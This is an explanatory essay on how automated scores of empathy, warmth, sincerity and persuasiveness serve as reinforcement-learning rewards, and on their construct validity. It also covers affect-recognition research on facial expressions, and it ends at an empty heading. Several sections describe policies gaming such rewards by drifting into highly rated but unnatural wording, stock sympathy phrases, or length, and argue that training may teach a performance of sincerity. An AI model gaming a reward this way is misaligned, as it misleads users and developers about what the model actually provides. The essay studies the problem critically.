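# Validity of automated sincerity and persuasiveness scores used as training signals

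## How a score of tone becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing. A second phase, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers people consistently. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, each reply gets a score, and the training program adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of reply more often. Engineers call the score the reward, or training signal, and the model being trained the policy. For an arithmetic problem, the reward can come from checking the answer. Nobody can check the tone of a condolence that way, so developers increasingly use an automated judge, a second program that rates replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy, sincerity or persuasiveness. It is still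 unclear whether these ratings measure the qualities they are named after, and what happens to a model when training raises its ratings.

Tone is a large part of what post-training changes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two replies to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt one tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the stress a normal reaction, suggests a single practice run and then encourages rest. Both give nearly the same advice. Training can favor the warm reply only if something scores it higher than the blunt one.

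### One training step

Take a person who posts on a support forum, "I am about to have an anxiety attack." Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, used this post to illustrate EPITOME, their scheme for grading how much empathy a reply expresses. It has three scales, each running from 0 (absent) through 1 (weak) to 2 (strong):

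- Emotional reactions: the replier voices warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" only hints at a feeling and earns 1. "I feel really sad for you" names the feeling and earns 2.
- Interpretations: the replier shows an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" earns 1, and "This must be terrifying" earns 2 because it specifies the experience.
- Explorations: the replier asks about feelings that the post leaves out. "What happened?" earns 1; "Are you feeling alone right now?" earns 2.

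A reply that only gives advice earns nothing on any scale. The total runs from 0 to 6.

Suppose a policy generates four replies to the post, and an automated judge applies the scales correctly. The replies here are assembled from EPITOME's examples.

| Reply | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Try talking to friends. | 0 | −2 |
| Everything will be fine. | 1 | −1 |
| This must be terrifying. | 2 | 0 |
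| I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. What happened? | 5 | +3 |

The update makes the long reply more likely in response to similar posts. It makes the advice and the bare reassurance less likely, and neither encourages nor discourages "This must be terrifying". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this comparison within a group as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for training on math problems with 64 answers per question. GRPO also divides each difference by the spread of the group's scores.

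Under this calculation, whether a reply is reinforced depends on the other replies in its group. "This must be terrifying" would become less likely if the other replies were warmer, so as the policy's average score rises, wording that was once reinforced no longer is. Every word in a reply also receives the same adjustment, because the judge gives a single 5 to the whole text. The update doesn't distinguish the question, which might help the person, from the sentence in which a program professes sadness.

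OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same basic loop for ChatGPT. OpenAI generates responses to a prompt, rates them, and trains the model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. It combines several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

Without a limit, the loop would keep changing the policy as long as some wording scored above the average. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what people want. To limit the changes, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and penalize the policy for moving away from it. For each word of a reply, the training program compares the probabilities that the policy and the frozen copy give the word. The average gap, on a logarithmic scale,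 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors words that are improbable under the frozen copy. A coefficient sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) explains that without the penalty, a policy can drift into language that the reward model rates highly but that is poor or unnatural. In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model, rose from 12.90 to 14.49, which means the replies were less fluent. They measured the higher figure after only 600 training steps instead of the usual 1,600, because perplexity kept climbing. The penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of whether it moves toward closer attention or toward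 stock phrases, so it carries no information about empathy.

### Four kinds of automated judge

People could in principle supply every score, but training would have to wait for their ratings because the replies don't exist until the policy generates them. Ma and colleagues ran 1,600 steps with 32 replies in each, or about 51,000 replies. By comparison, the whole EPITOME collection has 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, and to get it Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts each.

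Tone also has no right answer, and spending more on raters would not change that. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) analyzed 672 conversations in which people stated beforehand how much empathy they wanted from an AI assistant. People in distressing situations wanted far more empathy than people learning a skill. Judging tone therefore requires a standard that fits the situation, and developers have built such standards into four kinds of program.

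A classifier sorts text into fixed categories. EPITOME's classifier takes the post and the reply and assigns a level of 0, 1 or 2 on each scale. It is small and needs little compute, but it can return only the categories in its training labels.

A reward model rates how good a reply is with a single number. Engineers typically build one by taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a number, and training it on human ratings or on pairs of replies where people chose the one they preferred. Shayegani and colleagues built one that takes in a whole conversation and returns an empathy score between 0 and 1. They trained it on participants' ratings, and they also trained some versions to score a more empathetic rewrite of a conversation higher than the original and a colder rewrite lower.

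They also use an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a prompt describing the kind of empathy that suits the task. It reads the same conversation and returns a score on the same 0-to-1 scale. Its standard is a written rubric, which a developer can change without training anything. xAI used a similar method at commercial scale. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company describes using reasoning models to evaluate replies while it trained its chatbot's style and personality. xAI calls them reward models, though they are general-purpose language models used as judges.

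A language model simulates a user, responds to the policy's replies and reports how the user's mood has changed. The reported mood becomes the reward. *RLVER* (2025) presents this as a way to train empathy "without costly human annotation". A reported change of belief could serve as a reward in the same way.

### From EPITOME to generated rubrics

Sharma and colleagues built EPITOME to give feedback to the untrained volunteers who answer posts on support forums. Earlier computational work had mostly dealt with spoken therapy or had treated empathy as warm feeling and left out the communication of understanding. Their crowdworkers agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the classifier matched the labels about 80 percent of the time or better, depending on the scale. This accuracy somewhat overstates the classifier's skill, because 78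 percent of replies on one of the two forums contained no interpretation. A program that always answered "none" would have scored close to 80 percent on that scale, compared with the classifier's 87.5 percent. Sharma and colleagues also said that they measured expressed empathy, which may differ from the empathy that the person in distress perceives.

A year later, in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to train PARTNER, a model that edits a volunteer's draft by inserting or replacing sentences. The main reward was the rise in EPITOME score from the draft to the edited version. The model could have earned this reward by adding "That must have been really hard for you" to every draft, so the team also rewarded fluency, coherence with the rest of the reply, and a close statistical link between the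 reply and the particular post.

PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, compared with 0.75 for the same model without reinforcement learning. But the classifier that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so the gain mainly confirms that training raised the score it targeted. Better evidence comes from six graduate students in clinical psychology, who compared replies and found PARTNER's more empathic than those of every rival system. But they preferred rewrites by human experts to PARTNER's about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

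Ma and colleagues trained new classifiers on EPITOME's Reddit data and rewarded a reply for matching the empathy levels of a human reply to the same conversation, so a higher empathy level no longer always earned a higher reward. Their metric for this match rose from 65.70 to 69.43. ChatGPT scored only 64.79, yet human raters gave it 4.19 out of 5 for empathy and the trained model 3.73. The metric measures resemblance to a reference reply, and a reply can evidently be empathetic without that resemblance.

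By 2025 language models were good enough to replace the specialized classifier. *RLVER* used a simulated user. *Kardia-R1* (2025) used a rubric with readable headings, such as emotional grounding and consistency of personality, as an alternative to "black-box scoring". *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) split the rubric by point of view. One LLM judge reads an analysis that the policy writes before replying, and grades whether the policy understood the person. Other judges grade how well the reply expresses that understanding and how the person would probably receive it. *PERM* combines the three grades with a harmonic mean, so one low grade reduces the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Two perfect grades and one of 0.25 give 0.5 instead of 0.75. Another judge, acting as a bystander, deducts points for wordiness and flattery.

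PERM also roughly compares all four kinds of judge on one small model, which initially scored 60.1 out of 100 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. The model scored 59.7 after training with PARTNER's type of classifier, 61.8 with *RLVER*'s simulated user, 62.3 with a general reward model and 66.6 with PERM's rubrics. The comparison was not quite even, because Wang and colleagues used the *RLVER* model as released instead of retraining it on their data, and because EQ-Bench3 is itself graded by an LLM judge, which may favor a model trained with LLM judges. In their blinded user study, however, about 70 percent of participants preferred PERM's replies.

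Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, object that all of these rubrics stay fixed during a conversation, even though a person may want reassurance at first and practical guidance later. Their system, CARE, generates a new rubric at every turn, with new weights for understanding the person, acknowledging the emotion and helping the person act. They trained the rubric generator partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared.

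### Scoring a finished model and training on the score

The same automated judge can be used to evaluate a model or to train one. OpenAI runs evaluations on a finished candidate before release, and the results inform a decision without changing the model. A reward changes the model at every training step, so errors in the score have different consequences. EPITOME's classifier, for instance, sometimes mistook "You are not alone" for a strong interpretation. When Sharma and colleagues applied it to 235,000 forum exchanges, such mistakes could only make the averages less accurate. In training, the same mistake would score replies containing the phrase too highly, and the update would make the phrase more common. The classifier's accuracy on text by human volunteers would then be weak evidence of its accuracy on the policy's text.

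For this reason, a developer checking whether training worked needs either people or a judge model that played no part in the training. xAI used both to evaluate Grok 4.1. The new model beat its predecessor 64.78 percent of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic. xAI also ran EQ-Bench3, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. Its announcement compares the two Grok models' replies to the message "I miss my cat so much it hurts". The older model offers sympathy and asks for a favorite memory. The new one writes more than twice as much, mentions the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep and its demands for snacks at 3 a.m., and ends with a heart.

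Huang and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the same finished models. On EMPA, a benchmark of empathy fitted to the individual user, the better of their two CARE models scored 95.77 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.54 under Gemini-2.5-Pro and 38.44 under GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the highest score, is a sibling of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that scored replies during training. It does not appear to have favored CARE, since CARE's lead over the strongest earlier method was 44 points under DeepSeek, compared with 55 under Gemini and 13 under GPT-5.5. All three judges ranked CARE first, so the ordering is fairly solid as far as LLM judges go, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge.

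## What it means for a score of a social quality to be valid

Three LLM judges ranked CARE first, but their agreement doesn't settle whether any of them measured empathy. People can't observe empathy directly, so they infer it from what a person says and does. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. A score has construct validity to the degree that differences in the score reflect differences in the construct and not in something else. For example, a valid warmth score rises when a reply gets warmer but not when it only gets longer.

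Developers usually report reliability or accuracy, which are easier to measure than validity. Reliability is the consistency of a score across runs, raters or occasions. A program that counts exclamation marks is perfectly reliable but would be a poor measure of warmth. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a key, which helps only if the key is right. For a condolence, the key is the annotators' judgments, so accuracy means agreement with those annotators.

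Researchers usually test an LLM judge by checking how well its scores agree with those of human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that agreement varies a lot with the dataset, the property and the judge model, and that a judge can match people on average while differing from them about which replies are hard to rate. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge reproduces the raters' scores, including their mistakes.

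### Criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence

The term "construct validity" came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why psychologists needed it. Only some tests have a criterion, an outcome outside the score that the tester cares about. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can check later which of them became good workers. If the test predicts this, the employer needn't care what it measures. Persuasiveness has a natural criterion, a real change of mind, but warmth has no criterion that everyone would accept.

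Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion, such as a human rating, may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their imagined example, a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. When asked why one easygoing patient was rated as rigid, the psychiatrist recalls that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots, so it makes little sense to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the standard for judging the test. Much the same is true of a crowdworker's warmth label when it is used to check an automated score.

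Without a trustworthy criterion, evidence of validity has to come from a pattern of results. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further studies then find that it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit anxiety but not ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations a nomological network. For a warmth score, the network might include the prediction that deleting a sympathetic sentence from a text lowers the score but correcting the spelling doesn't.

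Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a procedure for testing validity with two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same quality. Discriminant evidence is a suitably low correlation with measures of other qualities. To collect both, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

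Two measures of the same social quality often disagree. Campbell and Fiske discussed a 1934 study of schoolchildren that used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy on the word test. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression of a person and repeat it under every heading. The word test's low reliability explains part of the disagreement. Its reliability for courtesy was only 0.28, which limits its correlation with the classmates' ratings to about 0.48, but 0.13 is far below that limit. The classmates' ratings had a reliability of 0.82, which would have given a researcher without the word test no reason to suspect a problem.

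An LLM judge that scores warmth, empathy and sincerity in one pass could have the same problem. If the three scores rise and fall together, the replies may really differ in all three qualities, or the judge may be scoring one overall impression three times. More scores from the same judge can't show which explanation is right, but a different method might, such as collecting reports from the people who received the replies.

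### A judge that agrees with people and measures length

In an invented example, a developer has 800 pairs of replies. People and an automated judge each choose the warmer reply in every pair, and they agree on 640 pairs, or 80 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.6, which many developers would accept. The developer then sorts the choices by length.

| | Judge chose the longer reply | Judge chose the shorter reply | Total |
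|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the longer reply | 630 | 90 | 720 |
| People chose the shorter reply | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

People chose the longer reply in 90 percent of the pairs, and the judge did so in 87.5 percent. Two programs that independently picked the longer reply at these rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80 of the pairs. Length accounts for all of the agreement. The developer then collects 200 new pairs in which both replies have the same number of words. People and the judge agree on 100 of them, as often as they would by chance.

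Running the judge again would not have exposed this, because it would score the longer replies higher again. Hiring more raters who also favor longer replies would not have exposed it either.

Matching replies by length may discard some real evidence of warmth, though, because writing more takes effort. The 50 percent figure also doesn't show whether people would notice real differences in warmth between the matched replies that the judge misses. To find out, the developer needs pairs of equal length in which someone has deliberately rewritten one reply to be colder.

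Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran this kind of test for a different quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They gave seven judges edited claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed how much the claim covered or how firmly it was stated. Human annotators decided whether edits of the second kind made the claim stronger. At settings where the judges kept 94.5 percent of their verdicts after an irrelevant edit, they changed only 31.9 percent after a relevant one, a failure that testing only for stability would have missed.

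Those percentages don't carry over to warmth. Putting a claim into a different register doesn't change its accuracy, but it may be the change that a judge of tone should score. The problem with length is more general. Chen and colleagues also trained a simple predictor that used only the surface form of the answers, and it reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. RewardBench, a test for reward models, was designed to remove the effect of length by requiring the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, so a judge could score better by preferring shorter answers.

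### Whether validity belongs to a test or to its use

Psychologists disagree about what the word "valid" applies to. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that it applies to the meaning people give a score and the actions they take because of it, not to the test itself. The American testing profession's official standards, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

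On this view, the validity of EPITOME's classifier depends on how its scores are used. Averaging them to measure empathy across forum exchanges is one use and rewarding PARTNER with them during training is another, so each needs its own evidence.

Messick describes two ways for a score to go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as an empathy score might if it ignored practical help, or it can vary with something irrelevant, such as length. One form of the second problem is what he calls construct-irrelevant easiness, in which clues in a test's format let some people do well without the ability being tested. This matters more in reinforcement learning than in a school exam, because training reinforces the use of any such clue.

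He also counts the harmful consequences of using a score against its validity, but only when they result from a flaw in the measurement. Suppose that a warmth reward makes users dependent on a chatbot. If this happens because the reward favors flattery, it counts against the score's validity. If the reward measures warmth correctly and warmth itself makes people dependent, the dependence is a policy problem for the developer rather than a flaw in the measurement.

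Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. Correlation isn't enough. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. A judge whose warmth scores follow only the length of a reply fails in the same way, because the reply's warmth has no effect on the score.

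For a score to be valid, the attribute it is meant to measure must also exist. If a language model has no feelings, no program can measure how deeply the model feels sympathy, even if the program's scores closely match human ratings.

I find the causal definition better for explaining what went wrong with a score, and Messick's better for remembering that a score can be valid in one setting and invalid in another. On either definition, a judge needs to be validated again when its scores are used for training. When a forum volunteer writes "This must be terrifying", the volunteer's understanding of the person may have caused the sentence, which then causes the score. A trained policy may produce the same sentence and get the same score because an earlier update reinforced it.

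### Expressed, perceived and held empathy

"Empathy score" is also ambiguous, because the score may measure expressed empathy (what the words show), perceived empathy (what the receiver takes from them), or held empathy (the speaker's actual state).

Suppose two people answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack." A bored volunteer pastes in "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying," and a close friend types "ugh. call me". EPITOME gives the pasted message 4 points and would give the friend's little or nothing. This ranking is right for expressed empathy, because the pasted message puts more empathy into words, but wrong for held empathy, because the friend feels more of it. Whether it is right for perceived empathy depends on the person who posted, who might well prefer the friend's message.

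Scores of expressed, perceived and held empathy each need different evidence. Trained coders can check a score of expressed empathy because everything they need is in the text. Evidence for perceived empathy has to come from the person who received the reply, and a crowdworker who reads the reply later and calmly is only a substitute. Evidence for held empathy has to come from outside the reply, such as what the speaker does next, how much effort the speaker makes, or whether the speaker would have written the same thing if nobody were evaluating it.

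If a caring person and an indifferent one send the same words, a judge that reads only text will give them the same score, apart from random variation. Among people who mostly write what they feel, a high score may still be a decent sign of real concern, but it would be close to worthless as a sign among people who earn a bonus for every sympathetic phrase. The same score can therefore be valid for expressed empathy in both groups but invalid for held empathy in the group with the bonus. A policy in reinforcement learning is much like that group, because it is also rewarded for what it writes.

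People who argue about whether a judge "really measures empathy" often mean different things by empathy. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two researchers who study aggressiveness. If one means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test is valid can convince the other that it isn't.

In an early, failed attempt to measure empathy, researchers defined it as the ability to predict how a briefly observed person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis then showed that the results depended partly on how the predictor saw people in general. Someone who assumed that everyone gives ordinary answers could do well without picking up anything about the particular person.

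### What is known about LLM judges as instruments

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether an LLM judge's verdicts follow its rubric. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judge models compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the verdict comes from the criteria, a formula that weights the five ratings should predict it, so Feuer and colleagues fitted such formulas and calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts they left unexplained.

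| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the rubric ratings leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Most of the criteria also correlated with each other above 0.93, much like the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty. A "style" score from such a judge is probably close to its overall rating of the answer.

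I have some reservations about the table. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject at hand, and fitting a single formula to all questions leaves any such adjustment unexplained. Some of the correlation between criteria may also be real, because a stronger model's answers tend to be both more correct and more complete. The judges are older than the ones that graded CARE, and none of the criteria was a social quality. Still, 87 to 90 percent is a lot for these caveats to account for, and the method takes few enough resources that anyone who trains on an empathy rubric could run it.

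Feuer and colleagues also used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic for how consistent a test's items are with one another. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why such statistics can't measure how good a judge is. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists. KR-20, a close relative of alpha for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for Claude's marks and 0.5231 for an error-free answer key. In simulations with Claude's error rate held at 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from about 0.01 to 0.68. This criticism doesn't affect the table above, which doesn't depend on alpha. But a developer who wants to know how often a judge is wrong needs correct labels to compare it with, and social qualities lack such labels.

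In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that built CARE) reject human labels as the standard. They studied emotional support by 49 models and argue that human ratings of such conversations correlate with each other only up to about 0.45, so agreement with people can't validate a judge. They propose three checks instead: judges from different model families should agree on how models rank, findings should hold up when other families of judges repeat the scoring, and scores should reproduce the known order of weaker and stronger models over a 17-month gap. Their five judge families reached 0.47 to 0.63 individually and 0.84 as a pooled panel.

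Replicating scores with different judges is useful because rerunning one judge greatly overstates consistency. Huang, Liu and colleagues found noise of 0.095 between two runs of one judge, compared with 1.439 between judges. But the gap between the 0.84 and the human 0.45 is less impressive than it looks, because pooling makes any group of raters more consistent. If raters correlate *r* with each other, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five judges who correlate at 0.5 would have a reliability of 0.83. If 0.45 is the correlation between two individual people, five people would reach 0.80. Huang, Liu and colleagues object that people's disagreements follow culture and identity, and that averaging hides these differences instead of removing them. That is fair, but language models trained on similar text can also share a bias, which averaging hides just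 as well.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, five language models reading the same transcript with the same rubric are fairly similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. On ESConv, a collection of real support conversations between people, the main judge correlated 0.75 to 0.85 with three others, but the pooled judges correlated only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and 0.15 on a measure that corrects for ties. Huang, Liu and colleagues report this and say that the certificates don't replace a study with human raters using the same rubric. Another weakness is that a score of general writing ability would pass the check against older and newer models.

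The researchers' best evidence comes from an intervention. On "advice restraint", or holding back advice when the user wants to be heard, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect and validate unless the user asked for advice, its score rose by 3.46. Its scores from two judges from other model families also rose, by 1.67 and 1.50. So the score responds when the behavior changes, though the size of the change depends heavily on the judge. It helps that advice restraint is an expressed quality, because anyone can see whether a reply gives advice.

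### The argument that training teaches a performance

People who distrust these scores as rewards usually have in mind some version of the following argument, in which "performance" means showing the outward signs of a quality without having it. There is a serious objection to each step.

1. **An automated judge has access only to outward signs, such as words or a voice.** But so does anyone who judges another person, and a thermometer measures heat by an outward sign well enough that people now trust it over their own skin.
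2. **The signs are only loosely tied to the quality.** But some qualities lie largely in the signs, as expressed warmth does, and a whole conversation that fits one particular person is much harder to fake than a phrase.
3. **Training selects the signs.** But developers can combine several judges, penalize drift from the original model and replace a judge once the policy exploits it, so that what training selects is a broad pattern of behavior and not a few stock phrases.
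4. **So the model learns to perform.** But if the surest way to produce the signs across thousands of different conversations is to have the quality, training on the signs will produce the quality too.

The argument's strength depends on the quality being scored. It is weak against a score of expressed warmth, because the developer mostly wanted the model to display the signs well. It is much stronger against a score of held sincerity, because the same words can come with or without the feeling. Perceived empathy and persuasiveness fall somewhere in between, and researchers can at least ask recipients about their reactions. The argument also leaves open how much training it takes before the signs no longer reliably indicate the quality, which experiments on overoptimization would have to measure.

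Cronbach and Meehl describe a check that suits the last step. Coaching can raise a pupil's score on an intelligence test. If schoolwork improves too, the test was measuring something real; otherwise, the coaching only taught test-taking. Reinforcement learning is like coaching on a very large scale, so the check after training should use an outcome that the judge never scored. PERM's blinded user study did this for perceived empathy. The same kind of study could not measure held empathy, because the participants, like the judge, saw only the replies.

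## Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

Affect recognition software infers a person's emotion from their face, voice, body or words. Companies sold it long before anyone scored a chatbot for empathy. Emotion, like empathy, can't be observed directly. But researchers can ask people how they felt, and psychologists have done so for decades, mostly in studies of faces. The evidence is therefore much better than any available for chatbots.

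The software depends on the assumption that an emotion has a characteristic outward sign, such as a scowl for anger. Microsoft once advertised a program that labeled faces in video with emotions, which it described as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quote this in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* as an example of what they call the common view. They reviewed the research behind that view for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science press release *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

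Few psychologists hold the common view in such a simple form. The basic-emotion approach, which owes most to Paul Ekman, allows for variation around a typical expression. An angry person may narrow their eyes instead of widening them, or hide the anger at work. But the approach still treats the typical expression as something like a fingerprint for the emotion.

### Reliability, specificity and generalizability

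Inferring happiness from a smile requires knowing how likely a smiling person is to be happy. Most experiments on how people express emotion instead measure how likely a happy person is to smile, by showing people something meant to evoke an emotion and recording their faces. These two probabilities can differ greatly, just as nearly everyone with measles has a fever but few people with a fever have measles.

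Barrett and colleagues therefore tested the common view against three conditions:

- Reliability: angry people usually scowl. (This is a different sense of the word from the consistency of a score.)
- Specificity: people who aren't angry rarely scowl.
- Generalizability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and cultures.

They name a fourth condition, validity, which requires evidence that the person is actually in the emotional state. They left it out of the review because studies almost never address it. No bodily measurement can settle whether someone is angry. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. So researchers rely on what participants report, or on their own assumptions, such as that a snake evokes fear. As with empathy labels, accuracy here means only agreement between human judgments.

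The review counts a rate of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. The largest meta-analysis it cites combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the intensity of the face correlated 0.31 with the measure of emotion. In the press release, Barrett puts the rate for anger at roughly 25 percent, which is above chance but means that angry people do something else with their faces most of the time.

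Much less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion. The review describes two field studies of the smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which is supposed to show real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled this way in the first study, all of them while interacting with someone, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Having an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

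A facial expression can be good evidence of an emotion even if its reliability is low, meaning that it often doesn't appear when people feel that emotion. If people scowled in only a quarter of angry moments but never at any other time, every scowl a program detected would indicate anger, but the program would miss the other three quarters.

The common view gets its strongest support from studies in which people look at posed photographs and pick an emotion from a short list. Agreement in these studies is moderate to strong, but partly because of the list. When researchers also offer stories about determination or puzzlement, people readily match scowling faces to them. Agreement falls when people supply their own words, and it falls further in small, remote societies. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently see a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners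 associate with fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania.

An emotion classifier with six output labels is limited in much the same way as a study participant who must choose from a list of six words. It can't label a face "concentrating" or "has a stomach ache", and measuring its accuracy on test photographs with the same six labels won't reveal this limitation.

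Better cameras and larger networks don't solve this either. The software first detects movements, such as a lowered brow, and then infers an emotion from them. In 2017, programs matched expert coders on more than 90 percent of movements in good laboratory images, but on less than 83 percent in everyday ones. Detection has surely improved since, but even a program that detected every lowered brow couldn't reliably infer anger from that movement alone, because many lowered brows have other causes.

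### How much a scowl reveals

Many older experiments used a single prompt with little detail for each emotion, such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which invites people to pose a stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used more detailed scenarios, taken from two books of Howard Schatz's photographs of professional actors performing them. In one, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The researchers selected 604 photographs and had 839 people read the scenarios, without seeing the faces, and rate each for 13 emotions. They used these ratings to sort the scenarios into emotion categories. Three trained coders then recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved.

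The score for how closely an actor's face matches the textbook expression is twice the number of movements they share, divided by the total number of movements in both. If each has four movements and they share two, the score is 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5. For most emotion categories, the median score was below 0.4, which counts as a weak match. The median was 0.44 for fear and surprise, 0.50 for happiness and 0.63 for awe, though only two scenarios fell into the awe category. Restricting the analysis to the 444 most intense scenarios did not reveal the textbook expressions.

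Actors scowled in about 30 percent of the 128 anger scenarios, or about 38 of them. About half of all scowls came from scenarios with some other emotional meaning, which implies roughly another 38 scowls across the remaining 476 scenarios, a rate of about 8 percent. Scowls were therefore nearly four times as common in anger scenarios as in the others, so a scowl does provide evidence of anger.

It still detects anger poorly when anger is rare. Suppose an office worker is angry in 50 of the 1,000 moments a camera records, and scowls at the same rates as the actors did.

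| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Not angry | 76 | 874 | 950 |
| Total | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

A program that reported anger at every scowl would be right 15 times out of 91, about one in six, and would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments. Scowls look more informative in the photographs because anger made up a fifth of the scenarios.

The study also had separate groups rate the photographs alone and the photographs with their scenarios. Ratings of the pairs had a median correlation of 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone, compared with 0.66 for the face alone. So people who saw both relied more on the scenario than on the face. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett describes a photograph of a woman's face whose emotional meaning changes once viewers learn that she is Serena Williams, celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 U.S. Open.

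Actors' photographs are limited evidence about feeling. Nobody checked whether the actors felt angry, and the emotion category came from people who read the script. Still images also leave out movement, which people use to interpret faces. But the study shows fairly well that even skilled people trying to convey an emotion don't all make the same face.

### Richer categories and larger samples

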